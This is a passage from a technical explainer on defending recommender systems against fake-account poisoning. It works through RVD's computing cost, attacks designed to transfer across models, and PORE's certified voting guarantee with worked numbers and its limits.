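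The delay depends on the recommender. On Yelp, the time per user rose from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds for matrix factorisation and from 0.16 to 1.27 seconds for CDAE, a neural network. If each of the example service's 100,000 users asked for one list a day, RVD would need about 1.5 hours of daily computing with matrix factorisation, or 35 hours with CDAE.

An operator must also choose k, the number of neighbours, without a known target to test it on. For matrix factorisation, Xu and colleagues set k to 12 on the two MovieLens datasets, 100 on Yelp and 650 on FilmTrust, which has only 796 users.

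### Attacks that allow for an unfamiliar model

Any defence that changes the model can also weaken an attack, because attackers usually design their profiles on a substitute model. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the 2026 attack paper described earlier, reports that an older attack raised its targets' hit rate at 10 by 32 per cent on the model it was designed for, but only by 16 to 22 per cent on three others.

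The new attack tries to close that gap by applying the idea behind adversarial training to the attacker's problem:

1. Train a substitute model on the real and fake data.
2. Find the small change to its parameters that weakens the attack most.
3. Improve the fake profiles against the changed model, and repeat.

The resulting profiles should depend less on the details of any one model. The tests of TCD and RVD above predate this attack, and part of the protection they measured may have come from the mismatch that this attack tries to overcome. But the attack searches only among small changes to the parameters, while TCD can add far more ratings than users gave, so a model trained on the added ratings may lie outside the range the attacker has prepared for.

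AGAS, also from 2026, uses agents that react to the recommendations they receive, so they could adapt to a robust model without knowing how the operator trained it.

### A guarantee from voting

A proof could end this contest between new defences and new attacks, at least for the kind of harm that it covers. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, obtain one by splitting the data so that a limited number of fake accounts can reach only part of it. The method works with any recommender algorithm:

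1. Pick s users at random and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Have it name one item for each of those s users. This counts as a vote. (It can also name several, but one is the standard setting.)
3. Repeat with many random subsets.
4. Give each user the N items with the most votes.

With n genuine and e fake users, the share of subsets that contain no fake is about

(n / (n + e))^s

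For the example service (n = 100,000 and e = 500), this is about 61 per cent at s = 100 and about 37 per cent at s = 200. A user gets votes only from subsets that include them, but the percentages for those subsets are almost the same.

The proof makes no assumption about what fake accounts do. It treats every vote from a subset with at least one fake as under the attacker's control, and every vote from a clean subset as unchanged. Suppose an item had a share q of a user's votes before the attack and a rival had a share q′. At s = 100, the item keeps at least 0.61q, and the rival can rise to at most 0.61q′ + 0.39. The item is certain to stay ahead if

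0.61q > 0.61q′ + 0.39, or q − q′ > 0.64

Few items lead by 64 percentage points. At s = 200, the required lead would be 170 points, which is impossible.

A top-ten list makes the attacker's task harder, because there are ten places to fill. To remove all of a user's original ten items, the attacker must lift ten others above the strongest of them. Each recommender has only one vote, so the ten have to share the 39 per cent. In general, to leave fewer than r of the original items in the list, the attacker needs 11 − r outsiders above the item in r-th place. If each outsider had 1 per cent of the votes before the attack, at least r items are certain to survive when

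share of the r-th item > 0.01 + 0.64 / (11 − r)

Suppose a user's ten items have 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 per cent of the votes. The third item passes because 12 per cent is more than 9. The fourth fails because it has 10 per cent and would need slightly more. PORE therefore guarantees that at least three of the ten stay in the list, and the other seven may stay too. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming the votes are split the same way at both subset sizes.

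| Fake accounts | Items guaranteed to stay, s = 100 | s = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7 | 6 |
| 500 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Jia and colleagues compared PORE with an earlier voting method for classifiers, which they adapted to recommenders. The adapted method treats each rival separately, like the first calculation above. On MovieLens-10M (about ten million ratings), a single fake account reduced the adapted method's guarantee to zero.

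The same proof works for any chosen set of items, not just the original list. For items that a user is known to like but that the operator held back from training, it gives a lower limit on recommendation quality. For example, suppose a user has 40 such items and PORE guarantees that at least three of them will be in the top ten. Then at least 30 per cent of the top ten is relevant, and it contains at least 7.5 per cent of the 40 items. Averaged over all users, these figures are the certified precision and certified recall.

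### How strong are the published guarantees?

Jia and colleagues plot the certified scores as curves that fall as the number of fake accounts grows. They don't list the values, but their formula shows where the curves must reach zero. In the best case, every recommender names the same item for a user. To push that item out of the top ten, an attacker has to lift ten others above it, which means splitting the contaminated votes among them. The guarantee therefore holds only if a tenth of the contaminated votes is less than the number of clean votes, so more than one subset in eleven must be clean.

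In their standard setting for MovieLens 100K, each subset has 200 of the 943 users, so one fake account gets into about a fifth of the subsets. The guarantee can cover at most ten fake accounts, an attack size of 1.1 per cent. For MovieLens-1M, with subsets of 500 of the 6,040 users, the limit is 27 accounts, or 0.45 per cent. That is slightly below the attack size on the example service and far below the 3 per cent used in the tests of TCD and RVD. Real users' votes are less unanimous, so their guarantees cover fewer fake accounts.

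Smaller subsets extend the guarantee but give each recommender less data to learn from. On the MovieLens data, voting reduced accuracy little or not at all. The table shows the share of the top ten recommendations that were relevant without an attack. BPR is a recommender that learns which of two items a user prefers.

| | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item-based recommender, trained once | 33.1% | 27.0% |
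| The same with PORE | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| BPR, trained once | 35.0% | 32.4% |
| The same with PORE | 35.2% | 36.3% |

These results come from subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, which are larger than the standard ones. At those sizes, the guarantee can't cover more than six and 13 fake accounts, respectively. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for the other subset sizes they tried, but acknowledge that small subsets generally make the system more robust and less accurate.

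A subset of 100 users on the example service would contain only 0.1 per cent of the accounts, a much smaller share than in any of these tests. This would affect obscure items most, because a recommender can hardly suggest an item that nobody in its training data has rated. An item with 20 genuine raters among 100,000 users would appear in about 2 per cent of the clean subsets, so it could get at most about 2 per cent of the clean votes for any user, even one who would love it.

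Large services also need many more recommenders. Nobody can train one on every possible subset, so the operator must estimate the vote shares from a sample. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders on each of the two smaller data sets. On MovieLens 100K, each user was in about 21,000 of the subsets. With the same number of recommenders and s = 100, each user of the example service would be in only about 100.

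A hundred votes aren't enough for a guarantee that must hold for every user and item at once. Jia and colleagues limit the chance of even one wrong guarantee to 0.1 per cent. With 100,000 users and 10,000 items, each estimate can have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. If an item got 20 of a user's 100 votes, the operator could claim only that its true share was at least 2.3 per cent. An item with no votes might have a true share of 28 per cent. The earlier table's guarantees of three items and one item would disappear. Ten million recommenders would give each user about 10,000 votes and much tighter estimates, but training them would mean processing 10,000 times as many user histories as training one ordinary model.

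The operator could use voting without the guarantee, since Jia and colleagues find that good recommendations require far fewer recommenders than the guarantee does. Voting alone might still weaken an attack, because most contaminated subsets on the example service contain one fake account and 99 genuine users, and that account is unlikely to control the outcome as completely as the proof assumes. But Jia and colleagues report ordinary scores without an attack and guaranteed scores with one, so their experiments don't show how well voting alone works against a real attack.

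### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee holds only up to an assumed number of fake accounts, and the operator doesn't know the real number. It may be more useful to calculate how many fake accounts an attacker would need before the guarantee failed. The operator could then compare that number with the price of accounts and its limits on new registrations.

The calculation also starts from ratings that contain no fakes. If a live service's ratings already contain some, the guarantee applies to recommendations that an earlier attack may have influenced.

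A more serious limitation is that PORE's guarantee doesn't rule out a successful push attack. It ensures that some of a user's items stay in the list, but doesn't restrict what fills the other places. Even if nine of every user's ten items were certain to stay, the attacker's product could take the tenth place in every list, which would give it a hit rate at 10 of 100 per cent without violating the guarantee. Jia and colleagues say they address only attacks on overall performance, and they leave a bound on the number of users who see a promoted item to future work.

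Such a limit is harder to prove because an attacker who wants to promote one item can give it all the contaminated votes instead of dividing them among ten. On the example service with s = 100, the target could receive all 39 per cent, while the leading item in the example above would keep only 12 per cent, so the target could top the list.

The target is certain to stay out of the top ten only if the clean votes for the tenth item outnumber all the contaminated votes. The tenth item has only 2 per cent of the votes, so if the target had no votes before the attack, the example user would be safe from about 20 fake accounts at most. Even if all ten items had 10 per cent each, the limit would be 96 accounts, less than a fifth of the 500.

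Tighter assumptions could improve these numbers. The proof allows every fake account to rate the whole catalogue. On MovieLens 100K, one such account would add 1,682 ratings, 1.7 per cent of the genuine total, and counting the ratings per account would expose it. Jia and colleagues suggest limiting the number of ratings per fake account in the proof, or using knowledge of how a particular recommender works. An operator could enforce that limit by capping how many ratings from each account are used in training. This would drop some ratings from very active genuine users, but it wouldn't require deciding which accounts are fake.
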